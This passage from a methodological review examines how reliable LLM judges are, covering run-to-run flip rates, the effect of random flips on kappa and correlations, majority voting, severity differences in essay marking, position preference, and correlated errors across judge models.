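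Yagubyan used more runs on fewer items, comparing each of 29 answer pairs fifty times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate (the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict on an item) averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. Yagubyan concludes that about one evaluation in seven would change if rerun. The true share is higher, because the flip rate compares each run with the most common verdict, and when two single runs are compared, either one can differ from that verdict. The published rates for each question imply that two runs would disagree about 18% of the time.

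Flip rates also varied widely around the average. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini had no flips on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini had none on ten, but each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight questions. The highest rate was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict, a tie, came up in 44% of runs. A rate above 50% was possible only because there were three possible verdicts.

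Not all of these flips are random, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would seem to change its verdict about half the time. The study uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, but the low flip rates make sense only if A is always GPT-4o-mini's answer. If A meant the answer shown first, a judge that always preferred the same answer would switch labels whenever the order changed.

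A second experiment, with ten runs per question at temperature 0, helps separate the two causes. The flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, so sampling caused most of the flips in the main experiment. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching, but for GPT-4.1-mini, position preference is at least as likely an explanation. All of that model's remaining flips came from seven questions, whose flip rates averaged about 33%. If the order was still shuffled and the verdicts on those questions depended entirely on that order, ten runs would give an average flip rate of 38%. Rounding would more often change only an occasional verdict.

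Other studies at a temperature of 0 also find stable judges. The share of runs that match the most common verdict is one minus the flip rate, so it allows a direct comparison between Yagubyan and Norman and colleagues:

| Study and task | Temperature | Runs matching the most common verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan, 29 close pairs, two judges | 1 | 86% to 87% |
| Yagubyan, same pairs and judges | 0 | 92% to 97% |
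| Norman and colleagues, MT-Bench, 17 judges | 0 | 97% on average |
| Norman and colleagues, JudgeBench, 17 judges | 0 | 95% on average |

Alpha between runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. The lowest alpha for any judge was 0.84. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) had 12 models label 534 items with each of three prompts, mostly to detect undesirable content such as harmful advice. Over five runs at temperature 0, the lowest percent agreement for any combination of model and prompt was 95.54%.

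On the same benchmark, MT-Bench, one study found alphas of 0.27 to 0.56 and another found 0.89 to 0.99. Sampling is the most likely reason for the gap. Yagubyan's two experiments give the clearest evidence, because they kept the judges and answers the same and mainly changed the temperature. Reasoning probably contributes too, since two of Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges were reasoning models, while Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning and had their judges write short verdicts. The two studies also used different models and selected comparisons differently, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from temperature alone.

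Item difficulty also explains part of the differences in flip rates between studies. Yagubyan's answer pairs are close calls, whereas many of Biskupski and Kleber's items have a fairly obvious label. A flip rate therefore describes a judge on a particular set of items, and a judge that is stable on easy items may flip more often on hard ones.

The evidence on whether written reasoning makes judges more consistent is mixed. In Yagubyan's test on ten questions, a step-by-step prompt generally increased flips, but the rest of the wording changed as well. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that asking for step-by-step reasoning made judges no more reliable. Biskupski and Kleber tested three prompts at a temperature of 0, including a step-by-step one, and found that stability differed by less than half a percentage point. Written reasoning adds text in which random differences can arise, but it may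 also let the judge work out an answer it would otherwise have guessed, and these two effects could largely cancel out.

### What random flips do to agreement with people

When a judge is rerun, verdicts that change in opposite directions partly cancel out in the total. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when the order was swapped, which can result from either position preference or randomness. Over ten complete evaluations, the standard deviation of this measure was only 0.0015 for a small Qwen model and 0.0026 for a larger one.

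These figures are averages over 9,750 pairs, so they are a poor guide to any single pair. If the pairs vary independently, roughly 4% of the small model's pairs and 13% of the larger model's would still switch between consistent and inconsistent from one evaluation to the next.

Random flips in the verdicts of a better-than-chance judge lower its agreement with people on average, however many items there are. Each flip turns a match into a mismatch or a mismatch into a match, and such a judge has more matches than mismatches, so random flips tend to remove more matches than they create.

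The size of the effect is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the judge's usual verdict matches the human label on a share a of the items, and each run departs from the usual verdict with probability f, regardless of the item. A single run matches the person if the usual verdict does and the judge keeps to it, or if the usual verdict doesn't and the judge flips:

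Aₒ = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f

Both labels remain equally common after the flips, so expected agreement stays at one half and kappa is 2Aₒ − 1. Substituting gives:

kappa of one run = (1 − 2f) × (2a − 1) = (1 − 2f) × kappa of the usual verdicts

With a flip rate of 0.136, the multiplier is 0.728. If a judge's usual verdicts agree with people 85% of the time, for a kappa of 0.70, its verdicts from a single run would agree 75.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.51.

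Random flips lower kappa more when one label dominates. If the person and the judge's usual verdicts both put 90% of items in one category, the same flip rate lowers a kappa of 0.70 to 0.34. Most flips then move an item out of the common category, where it probably belonged, and these random verdicts soon outnumber the judge's usual verdicts in the rare category.

#### When flips are concentrated on contested items

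The formula assumes that flips are equally likely on every item, but Yagubyan's results show that they aren't. The effect of flips therefore depends on how often the judge's usual verdict is right on the items where its verdict varies. If it is right only half the time on those items, a flip is as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one, so flips there don't reduce accuracy on average.

Suppose half the items are clear, with a flip rate of 3%, and the other half are contested, with a flip rate of 24%. The average of 13.5% is close to Yagubyan's. If the usual verdicts match people on all the clear items and 70% of the contested ones, overall agreement is again 85% and kappa is again 0.70. The loss of agreement from a single run is:

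½ × 0.03 × (1 − 0) + ½ × 0.24 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.063

The terms in brackets are the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. Agreement falls to 78.7% and kappa to 0.57, compared with a kappa of 0.51 when flips are spread evenly. The loss could be larger than the formula predicts if the flips fell mostly on items where the judge's usual verdict was right. That seems less likely, since close calls for a judge will often be close calls for people too.

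#### The same effect on correlations

For scores, the matching formula is:

correlation of one run = correlation of the long-run average × √reliability

The long-run average is the mean score a judge would give an item over many runs, and reliability is the intraclass correlation between runs. Yagubyan found reliabilities of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini when these judges scored answers one at a time. If each judge's long-run average had a correlation of 0.70 with human scores, the correlation for a single run would be 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 for GPT-4.1-mini.

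This formula holds even when the noise is concentrated on certain items. For each item, a score's deviations from its long-run average cancel out, so they add variance without changing the covariance with the human scores. Flips don't cancel out, because each one is a departure from the most common verdict.

In the simple case with two equally common labels, self-agreement is (1 − 2f)², so the multiplier for kappa, 1 − 2f, is the square root of self-agreement. On the same assumptions, Llama's self-agreement of 0.33 on SummaC means that a single run could not reach a kappa above 0.57 with any set of labels, even if its usual verdicts matched those labels perfectly.

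Dividing a judge's agreement with people by the square root of its self-agreement gives a rough estimate of what that agreement would be without random variation. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier report an alpha with people of 0.24 for Llama, 0.39 for the DeepSeek model and 0.43 for Qwen 3. The correction raises these to about 0.46, 0.54 and 0.57. The gap between the best and worst judge shrinks from 0.19 to 0.10, so randomness could account for almost half of the original gap. The correction is probably too large, because it assumes that flips are spread evenly, but a difference in agreement between two judges can still be partly a difference in stability.

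#### Random variation in the Amazon study

Bedemariam and colleagues report using a temperature of 0, so random variation probably had little effect on their agreement statistics. If Claude 2.1 had a flip rate of 3%, the average for Norman and colleagues' judges on MT-Bench, and gave top marks as often as the previous section estimated, flips would have lowered its kappa from about 0.45 to the 0.41 in the table. This calculation treats the scale as two categories because ratings of 1 seem to have been rare. A judge whose usual verdicts all matched the human ratings would need a flip rate of about 26% for its kappa to fall to 0.41.

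Random variation would also have made Claude's kappa differ between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 at most. The standard error of 0.08 from the previous section already includes this variation, because it covers every reason a single rating may or may not match. Randomness may have contributed to the small gaps between the five judges, but it can't explain why all of them were so far from perfect agreement.

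### Majority votes and switching sampling off

There are two obvious remedies for random flips: run the judge several times and take the most common verdict, or turn sampling off. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested both on SummaC. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on the consistent summaries and its accuracy on the inconsistent ones, so that guessing scores 50%:

| Judge | One run (mean ± standard deviation) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
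|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Majority voting over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For the DeepSeek model and Qwen 3, the majority vote was more accurate than the best single run, so the improvement came from more than avoiding a bad run.

We can use these gains to test the assumption that flips are spread evenly. Under that assumption, voting reduces the flip rate from f to 3f² − 2f³, the probability that at least two of three runs depart from the usual verdict. With the flip rates estimated from self-agreement, accuracy should have risen by 3.1 points for Llama, 3.7 for the DeepSeek model and 3.1 for Qwen 3. The actual gains were smaller, at 2.3, 2.5 and 1.2 points. We would expect this if flips occurred mostly on items where the judges' usual verdict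 was not much better than a guess. The estimates also assume that each judge used the two labels equally often, so the smaller gains support this explanation but don't prove it.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures are too weak to support their conclusion that switching sampling off hurts performance and that there is a trade-off between stability and accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points in the three models. The drop was about one standard deviation between runs for the DeepSeek model and less for the other two, so a second run with sampling still on could easily have scored that much lower. The standard deviations are also rough, since each comes from only three runs.

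The better-supported conclusion is that a majority vote of three sampled runs beats a single greedy run by 1.4 to 3.0 points, though it costs three times as much. The example with three opening sentences suggests that this is because several sampled runs can show which conclusion most lines of reasoning reach, while greedy decoding follows only one line.

Questions on which the judge's verdicts are more evenly split need more runs. Yagubyan drew random subsets of runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One run matched 86.6% of the time, three runs about 90%, and 11 runs 95%. If every question had the same flip rate of 13.6%, three runs would have been enough for 95%, but the contested questions raised the number to 11. On the 15 questions with an average flip rate of at least 10%, it took 15 runs to reach even 90%, and 50 were too few for 95%.

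When a judge's verdicts on a question are split almost evenly, finding the more common one takes an impractical number of runs. If one verdict has a probability of 54% and the other 46%, a majority vote needs more than 400 runs to find the more common verdict 95% of the time. It would be more sensible to record such a question as undecided. Yagubyan suggests a first round of five to ten runs to find the borderline questions, then 20 to 50 runs on those alone.

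With numerical scores, researchers can average the runs instead of taking a vote. If a single run has reliability r, the average of k runs has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For GPT-4o-mini, averaging five runs would raise reliability from 0.58 to 0.87. If random variation had lowered the judge's correlation with human scores from 0.70 to 0.53, averaging would bring it back up to 0.65. An average also keeps information that a vote discards, since a mean of 2.6 shows that the runs were split between 2 and 3.

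Repeated runs are usually worth the money for anyone checking a judge against human raters, since human ratings cost far more than model calls. However, the check should use the same procedure as the later evaluation. A kappa based on the majority verdict of 11 runs overstates the agreement to expect from a judge that will run only once per item.

### Why a stable judge can still be wrong

Repeated runs show which verdict a judge usually gives, whether or not that verdict is correct. If each run has a 40% chance of being right about an item, a majority of three runs is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 11 only 25%. Majority voting therefore improves overall accuracy only if it gains more on items where the judge is usually right than it loses on items where the judge is usually wrong, as it did on SummaC.

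*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes two LLM judges that usually repeated their own scores but agreed poorly with people. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave identical scores in all three runs on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34.

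Neither noise in the human ratings nor random variation in the judges can explain this result. The nine people's ratings had an unusually high average pairwise correlation of 0.97, and a typical answer's score from a judge varied by less than half a point between runs. Much of the error was leniency that persisted across runs. On average, Llama scored the answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen almost 10 points higher. Uniform leniency doesn't affect correlations, so the judges must also have ranked the answers differently from people. Llama's scores varied less between runs than Qwen's but were less accurate.

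Stability at a temperature of 0 is especially weak evidence of a judge's quality. With greedy decoding, a judge that prefers one answer by 51% to 49% gives the same verdict nearly every time, so high self-agreement at that setting mainly shows that rounding errors rarely change the output. Researchers have to run the judge with sampling on to find out which items are close calls.

Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement on JudgeBench of the judges Norman and colleagues tested (alpha 0.98), but its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.29. It also had the strongest position preference of all the judges. MiniMax M2.7 was among the less stable judges (alpha 0.88), but its kappa with the correct answers was 0.72.

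## Lasting differences between judge models

Two LLM judges can each give the same verdicts every time and still differ in how often they agree with the same human raters. One reason is severity, a rater's lasting tendency to score lower than others on the same items. Education researchers have long studied severity in human markers, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied their methods to language models.

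### Severity in essay marking

Sunkavalli had 12 models from four providers mark 2,377 student essays, three times each, and fixed the hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. 977 of the essays were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five skills. The other 1,400 were English essays from a public collection called ASAP. They covered four essay questions, and two trained raters had marked each essay.

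On the Portuguese essays, which were marked out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B's average mark was 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Random output accounted for little of the spread. When Sunkavalli also ran 11 of the judges at a temperature of 0, no judge's average moved by more than 9 points.

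Trained human raters differ far less in severity than judge models do. On the English essays, the gap between the most and least severe judge was 15% to 33% of the mark range, depending on the question, while the two raters differed by 1% or less. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times the raters'.

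A small made-up example shows why correlation can't detect such differences. A person and two judges mark eight essays from 1 to 6, and Judge B always gives one point less than Judge A:

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. This removes any constant offset, so both judges have a correlation of 0.90 with the person. Kappa compares the scores themselves. Judge A matches the person on six essays and Judge B on one, which gives kappas of 0.67 and −0.12. Their quadratically weighted kappas are 0.88 and 0.58, and their intraclass correlations for absolute agreement are 0.89 and 0.62.

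The same thing happened with real essays. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53 with the Portuguese scores, but Llama's scores were 40 points below the human average and Sonnet's were 189 points below. Llama's quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.38 and Sonnet's was 0.25. Kappa also differed between models that were almost equally severe. Amazon's Nova Lite was 148 points below the human average and had a weighted kappa of 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 was 147 points below and had a weighted kappa of 0.35.

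The Portuguese reference scores may be unreliable. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the collection has only one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify who gave them. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too severe depends on these scores, but the 219-point spread between judges doesn't, because subtracting one judge's average from another's cancels the human average. Errors in the reference scores probably also lowered all 12 correlations. On the English essays, the best judge for each question correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while a second trained rater correlated with the first at 0.62 to 0.77.

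Severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of that difference is an artifact of the human scoring, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that their marker scored too low. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still marked strong essays more severely than weak ones on two of the four questions, but showed no such pattern on one of the remaining questions and the opposite pattern on the other.

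### What calibration can fix

Calibration means estimating a judge's severity from a set of human-scored items and correcting for it. Sunkavalli tried this on the Portuguese essays after the preregistered analysis. Without calibration, the judges' root-mean-square error averaged 191 points. Correcting each judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced the error to 160 points, and using only 10 essays reduced it to 167. Also rescaling the marks reduced it to 154 with 100 essays, but the difference was too small to be sure that rescaling helped.

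Calibration removed only 16% to 19% of the error. The rest comes from disagreement about particular essays and any errors in the reference scores. The correction can still matter a great deal for individual students. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed by the human score but failed by Nova Lite's. Calibration cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed by Nova Lite's score despite failing by the human score.

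Calibration might also change which judge looks best, since severity lowers kappa. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays, corrected its scores on the other half and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed real changes in ranking, because that threshold is more than half the 0.20 gap between the highest and lowest of the 12 weighted kappas.

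### New versions and reworded rubrics

A judge's severity can change when its provider releases a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays:

| Change of model | Shift in average mark | Correlation with people | Weighted kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
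| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. Correlation never changed by more than 0.03, while weighted kappa changed by up to 0.15. Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher correlation with people than Sonnet 4.5 but a much lower kappa. Llama's kappa stayed the same because its average went from 30 points above the human average to 40 below, about as far away as before.

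Weighted kappa detectably changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while kappa stayed the same. The judges were hosted services, so some of the shifts could come from changes in how the provider ran the model. Sonnet 4 also became unavailable partway through the study and never marked the English essays.

An agreement figure therefore applies to one version of a judge, and a researcher who switches versions needs to check it again. A small sample can be enough. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would have revealed each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, though detecting the 19-point shift would have taken about 100 essays.

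Rewording the rubric, the instructions that define each mark, can also change how judges rank by severity. Sunkavalli had 11 judges mark some of the essays again with a paraphrased rubric and compared the severity rankings under the two versions. Kendall's tau was 0.89 in Portuguese, meaning that about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges changed places, and 0.56 in English, or about 12 pairs.

That difference may be partly because the judges were already close together. On the English question in this test, nine of the 11 judges were within 7% of the mark range of each other, so small shifts could easily reorder them. A bigger change to the rubric had a bigger effect. When the judges gave each Portuguese essay one overall mark instead of five separate ones, the severity of some judges moved by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or about 140 points.

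### Different responses to the same text

Judges differ in how they rank texts as well as in how severely they score them. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, five models judged one another's answers and their own, and three different models came first depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place when it was the judge and came last under the other four.

In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different providers rate 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, at a temperature of 0. On average, 34% of the variance in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on, and 33% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others. The other 32% came mostly from models responding differently to particular calls, but it also includes any leftover randomness.

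For example, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs in one call, which OpenAI's model scored 0.75 for political risk and Alibaba's Qwen scored 0.00. Both models mentioned the tariffs in their explanations, but Qwen didn't count them as a political risk. Calibration can't correct this kind of difference, because the difference affects only calls that mention tariffs or similar topics.

Newer models agree with each other somewhat more than older ones did. Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated three of the measures on 250 calls with GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rank correlation between the OpenAI and Google models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of managers' answers, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific words. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the newer models agree more with human raters.

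Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did compare recent models with people. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with one user's vote and in both orders. A judge whose verdicts differed between the two orders got a tie:

| Judge | Kappa with the vote | Ties | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 11.6% | 89.4% |
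| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13.3% | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 17.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 14.9% | 85.8% |

The kappas are low partly because the study left out the pairs that users called ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. If verdicts and votes were split evenly between the two answers, the judges matched the users' votes on 54% (GPT-6 Luna) to 70% (Flash-Lite) of the pairs where they picked a winner. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have lowered its agreement.

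The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. Lower agreement doesn't make them worse judges, since a vote records which answer one user liked, not which was correct. The judges also had lasting preferences for certain companies' models. Human votes ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine models, but both Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 ranked it fourth. Judges favouring their own family can't fully explain this, because OpenAI's Luna favoured Anthropic's models even more strongly.

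### Position preference

A judge that compares two answers may also have a position preference, meaning that it tends to favour the answer shown first or the one shown second. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the weakest preference, at 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B the strongest, at 0.192. Qwen's self-agreement was still 0.992. Self-agreement compares runs with the answers in the same order, so a judge that always favours one position will repeat its verdict every time.

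The study defines position preference as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the first answer, but its figures seem too large for that definition. Swapping the answers changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts. Even if every change favoured the same position, that position would win only about 59% of comparisons, a distance of 0.09. Qwen's published figure of 0.192 looks more like the gap between the two positions' win rates. Qwen has the strongest preference under either definition.

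The order of the answers can affect a judge's verdicts even when the judge has little overall preference for either position. MiniMax M2.7's preference was only 0.020, but swapping the answers changed 18.1% of its verdicts. Perhaps half of those changes were random. In the rest, MiniMax must have favoured the first answer about as often as the second, so the two effects cancelled out.

Position preference lowers agreement with people in a predictable way. When swapping the answers reverses a judge's choice, the judge must be right in one order and wrong in the other, as *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out. Its average accuracy on such pairs is therefore exactly 50%. If s is the share of these pairs and a is the judge's accuracy on the others, then:

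average accuracy = (1 − s) × a + s / 2

On JudgeBench, answer order decided Qwen's verdict on 36.7% of pairs (s = 0.367). Ignoring ties, Qwen would be right half the time on those pairs, averaged over both orders, so its overall accuracy could not have exceeded 82%. Its actual accuracy was 64.5%, which implies 73% on the other pairs. Without the order effect, Qwen might therefore have gained up to 8 points, but probably fewer, because the pairs decided by order are likely to be hard. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31 points higher than Qwen, so most of that gap has other causes.

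The order of the answers had much less effect on some of the stronger judges. On JudgeBench, swapping them changed 2.2% of Opus 4.6's verdicts and 2.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but 10.5% of GPT-5.4's. In Han and Kim's study, even Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on about one pair in ten, though some of these changes will have been random.

The strength of the preference also depends on the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more balanced, choosing the second in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found only a weak preference in Haiku, at 0.041.

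GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, choosing it in 273 pairs and the first in 27. Yagubyan reports that this model instead preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but those answers were probably GPT-4o-mini's own, whatever position they appeared in.

Benchmarks that always show the better answer first can make position preference look like accuracy. RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of better and worse answers, is normally loaded this way, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers because kappa would otherwise have been 0 for every judge.

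### Why models agree more with each other than with people

The models in the Amazon study mostly agreed more with one another (average kappa 0.48) than with people (0.39). Bedemariam and colleagues suggest that people may have interpreted complex themes in subtly different ways.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human ratings on seven sets of texts. It also tested Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each possible rating and writes no text. On all seven sets, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, weighted kappa averaged 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and the human labels.

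This pattern can arise even if the judges share no errors. When two raters' errors are independent, the correlation between their scores is the product of each rater's correlation with the true quality. Suppose the human label is noisier than the judges, with a correlation of 0.7 with the true quality, while two judges each have 0.9. The judges' correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but their correlation with the label is only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

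Noisy labels probably explain part of Rao and Callison-Burch's result. Six of their seven sets had several human raters per text, and on four of those six the judges agreed with the human label better than a single rater agreed with the others. The judges' shared severity probably also contributed, since Jev and all three LLM judges rated texts lower than people did on six of the seven sets. The judges also used the same rubrics, while the human raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions.

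The best way to find shared errors is to use labels with little noise. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled. For each item, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine got the same 51 items wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these shared errors were wrong verdicts of "contradiction", a one-sided pattern that random noise in the human labels would not produce.

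Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

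Judges can also be wrong when they are unanimous. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas judges whose errors were independent would almost never have been wrong. Han and Kim cite a much lower figure from the Chatbot Arena team, whose twelve judges matched the user's vote on only 60.6% of the pairs where they were unanimous. The two figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ and one user's vote is a far noisier reference than the majority vote of 100 people.

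Han and Kim's results suggest that noisy votes explain much of the judges' shared disagreement with the vote. Their three cheaper judges all disagreed with the vote on 15.8% of pairs, when 3.5% would be expected if their disagreements were independent. But when Han and Kim combined the votes to decide which of two models people preferred, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion in only one of 23 comparisons.

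Comparing two judges can reveal that one is poor, but not an error that both make. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion in 14 of the 23 comparisons and was right in seven of those. Haiku 4.5 reached the same conclusion as Luna in eight of the 14, and Luna was right in seven of those eight. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed in all 23 comparisons, including the one where both were wrong.

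## Differences across evaluation criteria

Bedemariam and colleagues' third explanation is that some models may be slightly better at judging certain criteria or subjects. Testing this requires studies with more than one criterion. In such studies, agreement varies a great deal from one criterion to the next, often more than between judges.

A criterion can lower agreement in three ways. It may be vague, so that two raters judge different things under the same name. It may require evidence the judge doesn't have, such as the article behind a summary. Or nearly all the texts may deserve the same score, which leaves few differences to agree on. Vagueness and missing evidence make the ratings themselves worse, while a lack of differences lowers kappa, alpha and correlations even when the raters are just as careful.

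### Four criteria for one summary

In *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), three experts and five crowd workers rated 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Coherence is how well the sentences build on one another, and fluency is how well each sentence is written. A summary is consistent if the article supports everything in it, and relevant if it includes only the important content. The same summary can score high on one criterion and low on another. One summary stated that an incident "was caught on a manhole cover", and the experts gave it an average of 4.7 for fluency but 2.0 for consistency. Another described the incident as "caught on camera camera camera" and got 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency.

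The three judges in Haldar and Hockenmaier's study agreed best with the experts on consistency, where alpha reached 0.726. On fluency, their agreement was low or negative. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found the same weakness in two newer open models. The table sets their alphas beside the share of human ratings that were 5s, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025):

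| Criterion | Human ratings of 5 | Gemma 3 and experts | Qwen 3.5 and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 25% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 89% | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fluency | 88% | −0.42 | −0.11 |
| Relevance | 22% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Top marks make up as large a majority of the scores for consistency as for fluency, yet both judges did fairly well on consistency. The lack of variation in scores therefore can't explain the fluency results by itself.

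The problem with relevance is different, because the experts often disagreed with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that the experts' alpha was only 0.398 for relevance, compared with 0.798 for consistency and 0.588 for fluency. Gemma and Qwen agreed with the experts on relevance better than the experts agreed with each other, but the judges were compared with the median of three experts, which is easier to match. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that relevance and coherence are more subjective than the other criteria. Less practised raters may not be able to distinguish the four criteria at all. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, dropped fluency and relevance after human agreement on the four-part scheme was near zero.

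The judges' self-agreement also depended on the criterion. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, the DeepSeek model and Qwen 3 largely repeated their own ratings for coherence and consistency, but had very low alphas between runs for fluency. The fluency scores may have been erratic, or so nearly constant that a few changes were enough to lower alpha sharply.

However, randomness can't explain the negative figures in the table, because Haldar and colleagues computed the scores deterministically. They used the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" to "5" to calculate an average score and rounded it, rather than sampling a score.

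### Why agreement on fluency is negative

Alpha can be negative even when a judge ranks summaries in the same order as people, if its scores are much higher or lower than theirs. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Gemini Pro model gave 77% of summaries a 3 for fluency and none a 5, while 88% of the human ratings were 5s. Even if Gemini had ranked the summaries in exactly the same order as people, ordinal alpha would have been −0.52, because the two ratings of one summary would usually be further apart than two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. Quadratically weighted kappa could not have exceeded 0.11.

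Adding four examples to the prompt raised Gemini's share of 5s from zero to 62%. With that distribution, the highest possible alpha is 0.43. The examples removed most of the gap in how high the scores were, but they may or may not have improved the model's ranking of the summaries.

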